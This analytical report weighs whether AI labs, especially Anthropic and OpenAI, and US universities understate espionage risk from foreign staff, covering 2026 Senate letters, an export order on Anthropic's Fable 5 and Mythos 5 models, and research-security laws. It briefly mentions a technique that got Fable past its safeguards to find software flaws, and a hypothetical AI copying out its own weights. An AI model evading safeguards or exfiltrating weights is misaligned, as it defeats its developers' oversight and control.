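The false applicants may have little to do with China. In an earlier report on the misuse of its models, Anthropic (2025) described North Korean operatives who used Claude to invent work histories, pass coding tests and do remote jobs at large American companies. If Anthropic's own false applicants were similar, it would catch more of them by checking identities than by asking about citizenship, since an impostor can claim any nationality.

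Anthropic called talent one of its most important advantages and warned that immigration policies might make it harder to hire and keep qualified people. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a 2023 letter in which the company had already blamed its difficulty in hiring AI experts on a domestic shortage and the limits of the H-1B visa system.

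The filing shows that Anthropic considers foreign workers important to its business, but Anthropic gave no count of the staff whom visa measures might affect, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026). *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that government data show 219 approved H-1B workers between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That figure covers every nationality and leaves out permanent residents and holders of other visas, so it can't replace the count that Senators Banks and Grassley requested.

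Anthropic also told investors that the US government might punish it for its views on AI policy through "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". If executives believe that, they have a reason to keep their staff's nationalities private, however seriously they take espionage. A published list of who depends on which visa would show a hostile official which visas to target.

### Hackers by name, insiders in general terms

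Labs say far more about outsiders who attack or misuse their systems than about their own employees. In September, Anthropic (2026) published case studies of groups that had used Claude in cyber operations over the previous six months, including some it suspected of working for states. It gave the groups code names and said it hoped the findings would help other developers recognise similar activity. No frontier lab publishes similar information about its employees, such as how many it has caught breaking access rules or how many have reported being approached by a suspected spy.

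The contrast extends to how Anthropic mentions China. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) lists the main China-related risks in the share filing as competition, access to markets, data restrictions, export controls and cyber threats. When Anthropic warned about pressure on employees, it referred to state-backed actors in general. An executive might choose that wording to avoid upsetting Chinese-born colleagues, or because other countries, including Saudi Arabia and North Korea, also recruit insiders.

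Labs aren't always open about hackers either. In 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI. Executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, according to *The New York Times*, which revealed the breach a year later. Much of what labs publish about hackers concerns misuse of their products, which happens outside the company and embarrasses it less than a breach of its own systems.

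Labs also have a good security reason to say little about insiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to help labs meet new reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union. It treats malicious employees and misbehaviour by the AI itself as the two main threats from models used inside a lab. It recommends that labs publish a summary of the risks from AI misbehaviour but give regulators the details of their insider defences in a confidential annex, because a dishonest employee could exploit those details.

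Labs' secrecy towards the public is poor evidence that they have played down the risk of espionage, though secrecy towards regulators would be better evidence. Delaney and colleagues want labs to give regulators records of security violations, a description of how they vet staff and the number of people with each level of access. They say this goes beyond current industry practice, and they call the missing information a safety gap. The laws in California and New York leave labs wide discretion over what to disclose. A lab that already keeps good records could supply this information with little harm to recruitment, since it would not have to name anyone or publish anything about nationality.

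### Which differences between labs are established?

The evidence about each lab varies in quality. Some comes from court records, legal filings and named appointments, and some comes from unnamed people whom journalists considered reliable.

| Company | Documented or stated by the company | Reported by others |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Intelligence veteran on its board; says it protects its technology "as a matter of national importance" | Tighter vetting in 2024; 22 counterintelligence hires in 2026; turnstiles and closed areas; level three or just below |
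| Anthropic | False applicants; state-backed insiders outside its 2025 standard; says it vets strictly and monitors insider risk | 33 counterintelligence hires in 2026; "internal risk" staff from intelligence agencies; level three or just below |
| Google | File logs, access limits and badge alarms, described in the Ding case | Tighter vetting in 2024; rethinking publication because of China |
| Meta | – | Closed building for its Superintelligence Lab |

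The table isn't enough to rank the labs. Anthropic appears franker about insiders than OpenAI, but it had to describe its risks in order to sell shares. It may show more counterintelligence hires because it grew faster or because it names jobs differently. The gap in Meta's row doesn't mean Meta does nothing. The table omits the Gladstone findings because nobody outside the investigation knows which labs they describe.

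Google's controls are the best documented because prosecutors had to explain in public how Ding got past them. No case in open court has examined the other three labs' defences against insiders.

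## How did labs respond when Washington turned to their foreign staff in 2026?

Between March and June 2026, officials in Washington raised labs' employment of foreign staff in a court case, letters to nine companies, work on a draft executive order, and an export-control order against Anthropic. If labs' need for foreign researchers shapes their judgement, we would expect them to have objected most to the measures that would deprive them of staff. AI companies did oppose a proposed ban on foreign employees using frontier models, and they won. The export-control order is harder to interpret, because the government's main complaint seems to have had little to do with spies among the staff.

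### The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic

In March, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said in a written court declaration that Anthropic's Chinese staff raised "adversarial risk". The Pentagon and Anthropic were then fighting over how the armed forces could use the company's models. Citing *TIME*, The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, too dangerous for the government to use.

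Michael treated other labs as a lower risk than Anthropic. Those labs also employ many Chinese-born researchers, so the presence of Chinese staff can't by itself explain why he considered Anthropic riskier. He may have known of some weakness in Anthropic's internal security, or the Pentagon may have wanted another argument against a company it was already fighting.

In April, some former national security officials and diplomats told a federal appeals court that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic was a pretext and therefore unlawful, according to MLex's *Former national security officials say Anthropic risk designation 'pretextual'* (2026). They pointed to the government's escalating threats and to the company's refusal to change its safeguards.

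Michael could have been right about the staff even if they were right about the designation. An official's convenient timing doesn't make a Chinese national with access to Anthropic's weights any less exposed to pressure. But when the government raises the nationality of one company's staff during a dispute and makes allowances for its competitors, every lab learns that such information can be used against it.

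### Nine questions from two senators

Senators Banks and Grassley sent their letters on 29 April to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and two smaller companies, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Only two of their nine questions concerned Chinese nationals. In the text published by Banks's office, the senators also asked how each company vets and monitors people with privileged access, how many such people it has, and when it would tell the government about a theft. In one question, they asked what a company would do if its own AI tried to copy out its weights or send secrets to China.

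Labs could easily answer most of these questions without upsetting their Chinese-born engineers. The two on nationality are more awkward, because a lab that said it closes some posts to Chinese nationals could face resignations and discrimination claims, and critics would call it reckless if it said it closes none.

The answers would be most useful together. Suppose the invented lab of 2,000 staff, 400 of them Chinese nationals, gives 100 people access to its weights. If it ignores nationality, and Chinese nationals are as likely as other staff to do work that requires access, about 20 of the 100 should be Chinese nationals. If only three were, the lab would probably already be steering them away from the weights, whatever its executives said in public. If 20 were, the senators could ask what other safeguards the lab was relying on.

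The senators also asked each company whether it could "robustly secure" its weights against Chinese attackers. An honest answer from OpenAI or Anthropic would probably have been no, since reviews in December rated both at or just below the third of five security levels. Admitting this to the Senate would be good evidence that a lab wasn't playing down the risk.

Banks's office set a deadline of 26 May, though Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* gave it as 20 May. The senators asked for written responses but did not ask the companies to publish them, so the lack of public figures isn't evidence that the labs refused to answer.

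### The ban that companies kept out of an executive order

The senators had asked which posts were closed to Chinese nationals. Administration officials considered a much broader restriction that would bar all foreign employees of American labs from using frontier models. According to Just Security, the technology news site The Information reported that companies objected and that the idea didn't appear in the 2 June executive order on AI.

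This episode is the clearest evidence from 2026 that AI companies will fight a rule based on nationality. They also had a lot to lose, because an engineer who can't use a frontier model can hardly help build one, and the ban would have applied to British and Indian staff as well as Chinese. A company could have opposed the ban and still believed that Chinese espionage was a serious and growing danger.

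What the companies offered instead would be more revealing, but they made their case in private, so outsiders don't know what it was. They may have proposed strict vetting for everyone with sensitive access, which would mean they disagreed with the government about the remedy, or they may have said only that foreign talent was essential, which would leave the government's worry about insiders unanswered.

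On 5 June the administration offered labs security help that didn't depend on nationality. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. The agencies could share intelligence about threats, stage mock attacks, improve security at data centres and help with "personnel vetting".

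Labs have good reason to want this help, because intelligence agencies know things about foreign spies that no employer could find out. But a lab that accepted would probably have to give the government information about its staff, and might not trust the government with that information. The same memorandum told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allowed, with companies that repeatedly acted against its policies. One of those policies was that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military relies on. A lab in Anthropic's position might hesitate to ask the Pentagon for help with vetting even if it was very worried about insiders.

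The 120 days ran out on 3 October. The number of labs that accept vetting help will be a better test of their attitude than their opposition to the ban, because a lab can accept the help without excluding anyone by nationality. The test will still be imperfect, since a lab may prefer to hire its own investigators.

### How an export order locked out Anthropic's own engineers

A week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department imposed on one company, Anthropic, much of what the executive order had left out. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners for defending computer systems.

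At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the order included its own foreign employees. The order also covered citizens of allied countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

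An export order could apply to an engineer in San Francisco because the deemed-export rule treats giving a foreign person access to technology as exporting it to their country. The rule normally requires a licence only for people from certain countries, so an employer might need one for a Chinese engineer but not for a Canadian. According to Just Security, the June order required a licence for every country and every foreign person. A Canadian engineer therefore couldn't use Mythos without a licence, even if she had helped to build it.

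Each licence application covers one foreign person. If the order had lasted, Anthropic would have had to apply separately for every foreign employee it wanted to keep working on the two models. That would have been slow, and the government could have refused any of the applications.

Anthropic said the order applied to "any foreign national", which would include green-card holders. Just Security used the legal term "foreign person", which excludes them. Many Chinese-born researchers have been in the United States long enough to have a green card, so the broader version would have affected far more of them. The narrower version is probably correct, because Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the term "deemed export" when he withdrew the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

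Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This was mainly a problem with customers. Anthropic could have sorted its own employees by nationality much faster, since American employers must check that their staff have permission to work. The shutdown shows how hard it is to apply a nationality rule to hundreds of millions of users, but it is little evidence of how hard that would be inside a lab.

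Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* called this the first known time the US had used its export-control powers in this way. A Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal pointed out that it also surprised companies, because the executive order ten days earlier had declared that the government was not creating a licensing system for AI models.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI said

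Anthropic obeyed the order, criticised it the same day and apologised to its customers. It called the affair a misunderstanding and argued that one narrow way around Fable's safeguards was no reason to recall a commercial product. It mentioned its foreign employees only when describing who the order covered, and it didn't argue that they should keep their access.

A lab mainly concerned with keeping its foreign staff might have defended them more openly. But Anthropic may have judged that addressing the government's complaint about the model was the quickest way to get them back to work. It also had reason not to draw attention to employees the Pentagon had described as a risk three months earlier.

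OpenAI was more direct, at least in private. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff in a Slack message that weekend that the company had argued forcefully to the government that a lead in AI can't last unless companies can recruit top researchers of every nationality. The State of AI took this account from The Information. Kwon reportedly added that the situation was hard to read and that OpenAI was still working out what it meant for other companies.

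The order had just forced OpenAI's closest rival to withdraw its best models, so OpenAI stood to gain customers. If OpenAI was lobbying against the order itself, it must have feared the precedent more than it valued those customers. But The State of AI doesn't make clear whether OpenAI made its case before or after 12 June, and OpenAI's Kwon may have been referring to the earlier fight over the executive order.

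Kwon's argument resembles the one his colleague Katrina Mulligan made in April. But he was writing to employees when foreign-born engineers across the industry feared they might be next. An executive would want to reassure them whatever he thought about espionage, so the message is good evidence that OpenAI opposed restrictions on foreign staff, but not that it underestimated the threat from spies.

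Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote that if the order became general policy, developing frontier models would be unprofitable and might be illegal, because so many foreigners work on them. This overstates the legal risk, since a lab could apply for licences or put only citizens and green-card holders on its best models. But a lab that reorganised its research that way would lose time as well as staff.

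### Was the government worried about spies?

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, keeping Chinese engineers away from Fable because of this weakness would have protected very little, since anyone in Beijing could have used Kimi.

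Officials gave different explanations for the order. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Sacks also said the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem so that it could lift the control "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ (2026). Another official told Axios that the models should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might take weeks.

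The Insurance Journal story suggests a wider motive, noting that the order came as Washington was growing more worried about insiders and stolen model weights. Earlier that month, Banks had written to the treasury secretary, the defense secretary and the national cyber director about protecting weights from China. The timing makes it plausible that officials were thinking about insiders, but doesn't show that this concern caused the order. Albergotti raised the possibility that the government was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon.

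These explanations predict different things about whom the order would cover and how it would end.

| Possible motive | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards on Fable | The order ends when Anthropic fixes them | It ended after Anthropic added a new filter |
| Foreign insiders | A focus on China, action against other labs and new conditions on staff | It covered all nationalities at one lab, and Anthropic announced no new conditions on staff |
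| Punishment for the Pentagon dispute | Action against Anthropic alone, ending with a concession on military use | It covered Anthropic alone, but the company announced no such concession |

The way the controls ended fits the first explanation best. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls. He cited a new evaluation of the models' "diversion risks", the chance that they would reach people or uses the government hadn't approved. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but had announced no change in who worked on the models.

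Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, report serious weaknesses quickly, devote staff and computing power to joint research, and help develop an industry-wide standard. None of these promises concerned vetting, access to model weights or the nationality of employees. If officials were worried mainly about a Chinese engineer at Anthropic, they accepted terms that did not change her position. Officials and the company may have agreed on something in private, but nothing public suggests it.

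The order could have delayed the repair it was meant to bring about, because any foreign engineers on Anthropic's safeguards team would have needed a licence to test the new filter on Fable itself.

### Why 18 days can't measure the cost or the benefit

The controls lasted 18 days. They alarmed foreign staff, but ended much too soon to show how many would leave under a lasting restriction or how many thefts it would prevent.

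Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers and found that 13 left American institutions over six years, or about 2.2% a year. If the 400 Chinese nationals in the hypothetical lab left the country at that rate, roughly nine would go each year, compared with an expected 0.40 thefts a year by Chinese nationals there.

| Invented lab with 400 Chinese nationals | In 18 days | In a year |
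|---|---|---|
| Departures from the country at the usual rate | 0.4 | 9 |
| Departures if the rate doubled | 0.9 | 17 |
| Expected thefts by Chinese nationals | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Nobody could distinguish 0.4 departures from 0.9. After a year, the difference between nine and 17 would be noticeable, though some of it might be chance. Even then, the lab couldn't measure the benefit, because it would usually see no thefts in a year with or without the restriction. To get evidence that such a rule prevents espionage, a government would have to keep it in place at many labs for many years.

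These figures also leave out people who hadn't yet arrived. A student in Beijing who read about the order in June might have decided not to apply to an American university, and her absence would show up years later, if at all. Critics warned that the order would drive talent to countries with lighter rules, which is a reasonable prediction, but the order ended before anyone could test it.

The security benefit would have been limited in any case. A lasting order might have stopped foreign engineers who had worked on Mythos from copying the weights, but they already knew how their team had trained it. To protect the methods behind the next model, Anthropic would have had to keep foreign staff away from much more of its research.

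### After the order

The settlement applied only to the two models, so labs still don't know whether the government will do the same to the next one. Just Security urged the government to publish general rules instead, based on the technology control plans that defence contractors and chipmakers use to decide who may see what.

In August a member of the House introduced a bill to keep "certain foreign nationals" out of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The American Institute of Physics' entry for the bill, *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no co-sponsors. The bill's stated purpose covers government laboratories, not private companies such as OpenAI. It is a weak sign that some in Congress still favour exclusion by nationality, because members introduce many bills that never pass.

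Supporters of tighter rules got a much better example in October, when Abdulrahman Alfozan was arrested over a recorder hidden at OpenAI. *The Washington Post* reported that the case had revived fears that American technology companies were hiring spies. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) soon added to those fears with the allegation in its headline.

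Federal officials used the arrest to stress how much was at stake. CFW (2026) copied the Justice Department's announcement, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, to the online forum Free Republic. In it, Kash Patel, the FBI director, called protecting advanced AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case showed why the country had to win the race to superintelligence. Neither called for labs to stop hiring foreigners, though the announcement's title began with Alfozan's nationality.

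A citizens-only hiring policy would have excluded Alfozan, whom the June order probably wouldn't have affected because he had a green card. But the policy would also exclude every other permanent resident, including Chinese-born researchers who have spent most of their careers in the United States. It would still have missed spies who were American citizens, such as Abouammo of Twitter and Zheng of GE Power. Immigrant staff who have done nothing wrong have reason to fear such a policy, because many of them would lose their jobs.

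OpenAI's part in the case counts in its favour. Its staff found the recorder on 30 September, and the FBI arrested Alfozan nine days later. *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI* (Goswami, 2026) treats the FBI's speed and the publicity as signs of how high the stakes had become for both the government and the labs. The complaint relies on OpenAI's camera footage and its examination of the device, so the company almost certainly cooperated with the investigation. By contrast, OpenAI had told neither the FBI nor the public about the 2023 break-in to its messaging system.

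## Have universities played down the risk?

American universities readily tell Congress that China spies on research. Critics have a stronger case against universities' actions than against their statements. Some large universities kept poor records of what their Chinese students worked on, and many ended ties with military-linked Chinese institutions only after Congress or the Pentagon pressed them. But a spy has less to take from a university than from an AI lab, and for decades the government agreed with universities that openness was worth the risk.

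### Fees, doctoral students and joint papers

AI labs want Chinese-born researchers for their skill, and universities want them for both their skill and their fees. The Institute of International Education counted about 266,000 students from China at American universities in 2024–25, down from about 372,000 five years earlier. Most of the fees come from undergraduates and master's students, most of whom pay for their courses. Doctoral students do most of the research, and universities usually waive their tuition and pay them to teach or do research.

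In 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party collected figures from six universities. At one of them, Chinese nationals made up more than 20% of doctoral students but supplied only 0.2% of net tuition from doctoral degrees, according to the committee's report, *From Ph.D. to PLA*. Another university told the committee that 1,115 of its 2,580 Chinese graduate students relied mainly on a paid assistantship. If the other 1,465 paid an average of $30,000 a year, an invented figure, they would bring in about $44 million a year.

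A university that stopped admitting Chinese doctoral students would therefore lose little tuition but many of the people who run its experiments. The committee takes the same figures as proof that taxpayers are training a rival's scientists. It argues that each funded place could have gone to an American, but that is true only where a qualified American wanted the place.

Chinese partners also help professors publish, and joint papers attract citations, which count in university rankings. Some universities receive large gifts and contracts from China. Harvard has reported more than $600 million, the most of any American university, according to the House Education and Workforce Committee's *Compromised Independence*, a 2026 report written with the Select Committee. But if that money arrived over ten years, it made up less than 1% of Harvard's revenue, which is more than $6.5 billion a year.

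Like universities, President Trump has sought more Chinese students. His plan was to admit 600,000, more than twice the number then enrolled, and the Select Committee warned that a larger number would endanger national security (Washington Times, 2025).

### Why universities defend the right to publish

The exemption of fundamental research from most export controls comes from Cold War policy. In 1985 the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which is still in force. Under the directive, fundamental research should stay as unrestricted as possible, and the government should classify any federally funded university research it wants to keep secret.

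A project loses the exemption if its researchers don't intend to publish, or if they accept commercial or national security restrictions, according to *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown.

Suppose a professor and a Chinese doctoral student find a better way to train robots and plan to publish it. She can teach him everything about the method without a licence because research intended for publication is exempt. If a company pays for the project and can block publication, the exemption no longer applies. The university might then need a licence before he could continue, depending on the technology, his nationality, his other affiliations and how he would use what he learned.

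Universities defend the exemption because without it they would have to separate students in the same laboratory by nationality. Visa-holders earn more than half of American doctorates in computing, so many research groups would struggle to work that way. The exemption is also convenient because it lets a university obey the law without asking whether a particular collaboration is wise.

The Select Committee argues that research is called "fundamental" because researchers plan to publish it, not because it carries little risk. A partner inside a project sees raw data, failed experiments and unpatented inventions long before the paper comes out. This is the committee's best argument, and a case from Duke University illustrates it. In 2006 a Duke laboratory with Air Force funding built a prototype "invisibility cloak" that deflected microwaves. Ruopeng Liu, a Chinese doctoral student, encouraged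 the group to work with a laboratory in China, and Duke's faculty agreed.

Liu then allegedly sent unpublished work to China, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025). Duke lost patents and royalties, and a Chinese group published some of the findings first. Duke would have published the physics eventually, but that would not have given a Chinese laboratory a head start.

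### What the House investigators documented

In *Fox in the Henhouse*, the committee counted about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and had Chinese partners. Just over half involved institutions that the committee places in China's defence research and industrial system. The count shows that such collaboration was common, but it doesn't measure how much of it helped the Chinese military. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *'Lack of Legal Guardrails'*, an earlier committee report claimed that hundreds of millions of dollars in federal research money had helped China over a decade, but that figure is the size of the grants rather than the value of what China gained.

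The committee also defines military-linked universities broadly. It includes seven institutions that specialise in defence research, known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence", and 58 that a Chinese defence agency helps to run. Among the 58 are Peking, Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong, which teach a lot of civilian computer science. The committee wants the State Department to deny visas to applicants affiliated with any of these 65 universities. Such a rule could have kept out Kaiming He, a Tsinghua graduate who is now a professor at MIT, depending on how officials defined affiliation.

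*From Ph.D. to PLA* contains better evidence that universities paid too little attention. University officials said they relied on the State Department's decision to grant a visa when judging whether a student was a security risk. But a visa officer can't foresee every project a student will join over five years, so the university has to keep track. The University of Maryland did not comprehensively track what kind of research its students did. It told the committee that its payroll records showed a student's department but not the laboratory or project.

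A university with records like these will have trouble spotting a problem. That could suit a university that prefers not to know, but Maryland may never have had a reason to collect the information, because students often change projects and the law didn't require a licence for most of their work.

The committee goes further, writing that Chinese students often return home and apply what they learned to technologies used against the United States. Its main evidence is a list of where current students studied before. The list can identify people who deserve a closer look, but it can't show how many later worked for the Chinese military.

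The Harvard investigation drew on thousands of pages of documents and on interviews with staff. Harvard told the investigators that it lacked the infrastructure to identify, track and screen its research partnerships, but it could have paid for such a system many times over. This is the clearest evidence the committees published that a university discounted the risk, because Harvard controlled the spending.

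The committees also asked why Harvard wouldn't act against China and replied, "The likely answer: money." They based this on the $600 million and on a series of decisions that they thought favoured Beijing. But some of those decisions, including how Harvard disciplined students after a protest and how one official answered a question about the Uyghurs, had nothing to do with stolen research. The committees also acknowledged that many of the research relationships they criticised were legal.

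One detail suggests that money mattered. Harvard has a separate non-profit organisation, Harvard Global, whose website offered to accept funding when the university could not take it for "legal or financial reasons". According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Select Committee Investigation* (2026), Harvard deleted the wording after seeing a draft of the report. The committees wrote that Harvard Global "appears" to have been set up to avoid disclosing foreign gifts.

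The money explanation also fits poorly with the committee's own figures on doctoral students. If these students pay almost no tuition, a university that resists restrictions on them is probably protecting its research rather than its tuition income.

### Spies at Stanford

*INVESTIGATION*, published in May 2025 by the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, opens with someone who called himself Charles Chen and posed as a Stanford student online. He contacted several students, nearly all of them women researching China. He urged one, whom the article calls Anna, to visit Beijing, offered to pay for the trip and mentioned personal details she had never told him. She went to the authorities, who found he had no connection with Stanford. Experts who advised her thought he probably worked for China's Ministry of State Security.

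This is good evidence that "Chen" approached a student. But he was an outsider, so Stanford couldn't have stopped him by admitting fewer people from China.

The paper also claims that China is running a widespread intelligence operation through students on campus. Its reporters interviewed more than a dozen people, most of them anonymously. One Chinese national told them that many Chinese students have handlers who want to know what is happening at Stanford. A second student said a professor had described a conversation in which a third student admitted meeting a handler. A faculty member reasoned that if Chinese students at Edinburgh had handlers, those at Stanford must too.

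People who fear for relatives in China have good reason to stay anonymous, and several of these accounts may be true. But the accounts can't show how many of Stanford's roughly 1,129 Chinese students report to anyone, or what they pass on. The paper defines spying as secretly collecting information about enemies or competitors, "not in any legal capacity". That definition could cover a student who tells a consulate about his classmates' politics. This would be a serious abuse, but not theft of research.

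The reporters also wrote that China's intelligence law leaves students no choice but to obey. Yet an expert they interviewed said that some students resist by handing over as little sensitive information as they can. The China Scholarship Council, which pays for an estimated 15% of Chinese students in the United States, reportedly requires regular reports on their research. A university could directly ask students of any nationality whether they have to meet such a requirement.

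The one case the paper names is weaker than it looks. In 2020 prosecutors accused Chen Song, a visiting researcher at Stanford, of hiding her ties to the Chinese military to get a visa. The paper reports the charges but doesn't mention that the Justice Department dropped them in 2021.

The newspaper's sources said that professors and administrators used accusations of racial profiling to block investigations, and that Stanford kept espionage cases quiet. If so, fear of seeming racist had the same effect at Stanford that Leopold Aschenbrenner said it had at OpenAI. One expert interviewed for the article also said that a "whole community" used such claims as a weapon. That charge is hard to test because the expert is anonymous and named nobody. Some professors may have objected to investigations because earlier ones had harmed innocent colleagues.

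### What universities admit and what they oppose

The fullest argument for treating espionage mainly as a problem of honesty is JASON's 2019 report, *Fundamental Research Security*. The National Science Foundation had asked JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the government, how to protect open research. JASON accepted that some of China's conduct broke the norms of science, but found that nobody had defined the scale of the problem well. It recommended that universities and funders treat hidden foreign commitments as violations of research integrity, and that the government reaffirm the 1985 directive.

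This would catch a professor of any nationality who hides a Chinese salary, but it would do little about a doctoral student who has nothing to disclose when he arrives and comes under pressure two years later.

When John Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, introduced the SAFE Research Act in 2025, universities had to say more precisely what they would accept. The bill would have cut off federal science funding to researchers who worked with "hostile foreign entities". Researchers and universities would have had to sever such ties for at least five years before becoming eligible again, according to COSSA's *ICYMI*, a bulletin for social scientists. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the House included the act in its annual defence bill, which passed along party lines, but the Senate left it out of its version.

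The Association of American Universities (AAU) and APLU, which represents public and land-grant universities, asked Congress to drop the bill. In their October letter, AAU and APLU (2025) wrote that they were "well aware of the need to prohibit certain types of collaborations", but objected that the bill would cover every language programme, conference and study-abroad agreement with a Chinese university, and would punish professors for papers they had already published. The committee described the bill more narrowly, as a ban on working with entities that posed a national security risk.

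In a November letter, the AAU, the American Council on Education (ACE) and 16 other associations acknowledged foreign threats to national security "through economic espionage and malign influence activities". They supported extending a ban on Pentagon funding for researchers who receive support from institutions officially listed as problematic. They opposed a rule that would make universities vouch for researchers years after a project ended, because universities can't keep track of people who have left. They suggested that the government write the obligation into its grant agreements instead.

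These positions are specific, and they include a restriction that burdens universities. A year earlier, the associations had concerns about proposals to deny Pentagon money to institutions with certain foreign ties, which are listed in *AAU Sends Letter With NDAA Recommendations*, a Duke University digest. They may have changed position because Congress settled on a narrower rule tied to an existing list, or because the rule had become law and they had little to gain by opposing it.

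The November letter also contains a clear sign of financial interest. The associations opposed a separate ban on contracts with certain foreign entities and asked that any ban exempt tuition and fees. The exemption would keep an ordinary student's bill from counting as a forbidden contract, but it would also protect the universities' income from those payments.

The weakest part of AAU and APLU's argument is their claim to Congress that existing safeguards "are working". They gave no figures to support it, and universities with records like Maryland's or Harvard's would find it hard to know whether it is true.

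Universities could, however, cite the Pentagon's August 2025 guidance in their defence. It stated that the benefits of open research "greatly outweigh" any security gained by controlling it. Unlike universities, the Pentagon doesn't collect tuition or need Chinese co-authors to improve its ranking. Its research managers want good science and may have their own blind spots, as the Select Committee argued, but their agreement with universities suggests that self-interest isn't the only reason to value openness.

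Universities have also opposed making researchers' origins public. In a letter posted by AACN (2023), a nursing-education association, higher-education groups objected to a proposal that universities publish the birthplace, citizenship and immigration status of researchers with Pentagon funding. They argued that universities could share this information privately with the funder, and that a public list would add little security and could help Chinese intelligence choose targets.

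Some critics of universities also oppose blanket bans on foreign researchers. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America’s Research Labs Are Wide Open to Espionage* predicts that universities will resist closer vetting, but it calls such bans "draconian".

Congress left the SAFE Research Act out of the final defence law. In May 2026 Moolenaar and Senator Banks introduced a replacement, the SIRA Act. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026) presents the bill as a way to turn the administration's actions into law. *Proposed SIRA Act May Signal Expanded Restrictions on Foreign Research Collaborations* (2026), by the law firm Choate, says it would ban federal research money for collaborations with people or organisations on the government's restricted lists, and warns that it defines collaboration to include routine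 activities.

The new bill relies on existing lists, an approach the associations had praised. If they fight it as hard as they fought the SAFE Research Act, their complaint about breadth will look more like an objection to restrictions in general. They would have a fair reply if the bill treated a routine exchange between scientists as a partnership.

### Did they act before their funding was at stake?

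Congress passed neither bill, but universities already faced many rules in 2026. NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum of January 2021, aimed to protect federally funded research. The Biden administration then told agencies to collect more information from universities and to require research-security programmes. The National Science Foundation now restricts grants for people in "malign" foreign talent programmes and requires security training. Universities must report large foreign gifts and contracts through a new government website. Mayer Brown warns that a university that breaks the terms of its grants may also face a lawsuit for defrauding the government.

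Universities have hired staff and written policies to meet these requirements. The AAU lists the measures in *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats* and says it wants Congress to avoid rules that are "duplicative, unnecessary, or counterproductive". The list is therefore a lobbying document as well as a record. The timing of the measures matters more than the list itself, because money or a government demand can explain a step that came late.

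| Step | When | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| The University of Chicago ends its Confucius Institute, a language centre backed by China's government | 2014 | Professors objected; no federal penalty |
| Nearly all the remaining Confucius Institutes close | 2019–2023 | Congress had made some Pentagon money depend on it |
| Universities adopt new disclosure rules and security training | From 2021 | Federal agencies required them |
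| The University of Illinois ends a joint institute and degree programmes with Chinese universities | July 2025 | House investigation under way |
| Purdue bars funding and visiting scholars from "foreign adversary" countries | 2025 | House committee had raised concerns |
| Thirty universities end ties with foreign institutions | August–October 2026 | Pentagon threatened their funding |

Illinois's partner in the joint engineering institute, Zhejiang University, had done cybersecurity research for the Ministry of State Security, according to the Select Committee. Illinois also cancelled six agreements that gave students from Chinese universities priority in admissions. It gave up a lot, but only after Congress asked about the partnerships.

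Purdue's new rules also limit sabbaticals and other travel to adversary countries and bar transfers of intellectual property to those countries. Under the rules, Purdue treats any visiting scholar from China as a risk, whatever that person's record, which is further than many labs have gone. The rules the committee praised did not ban Chinese degree applicants, and any claim that Purdue turned such applicants away needs separate evidence.

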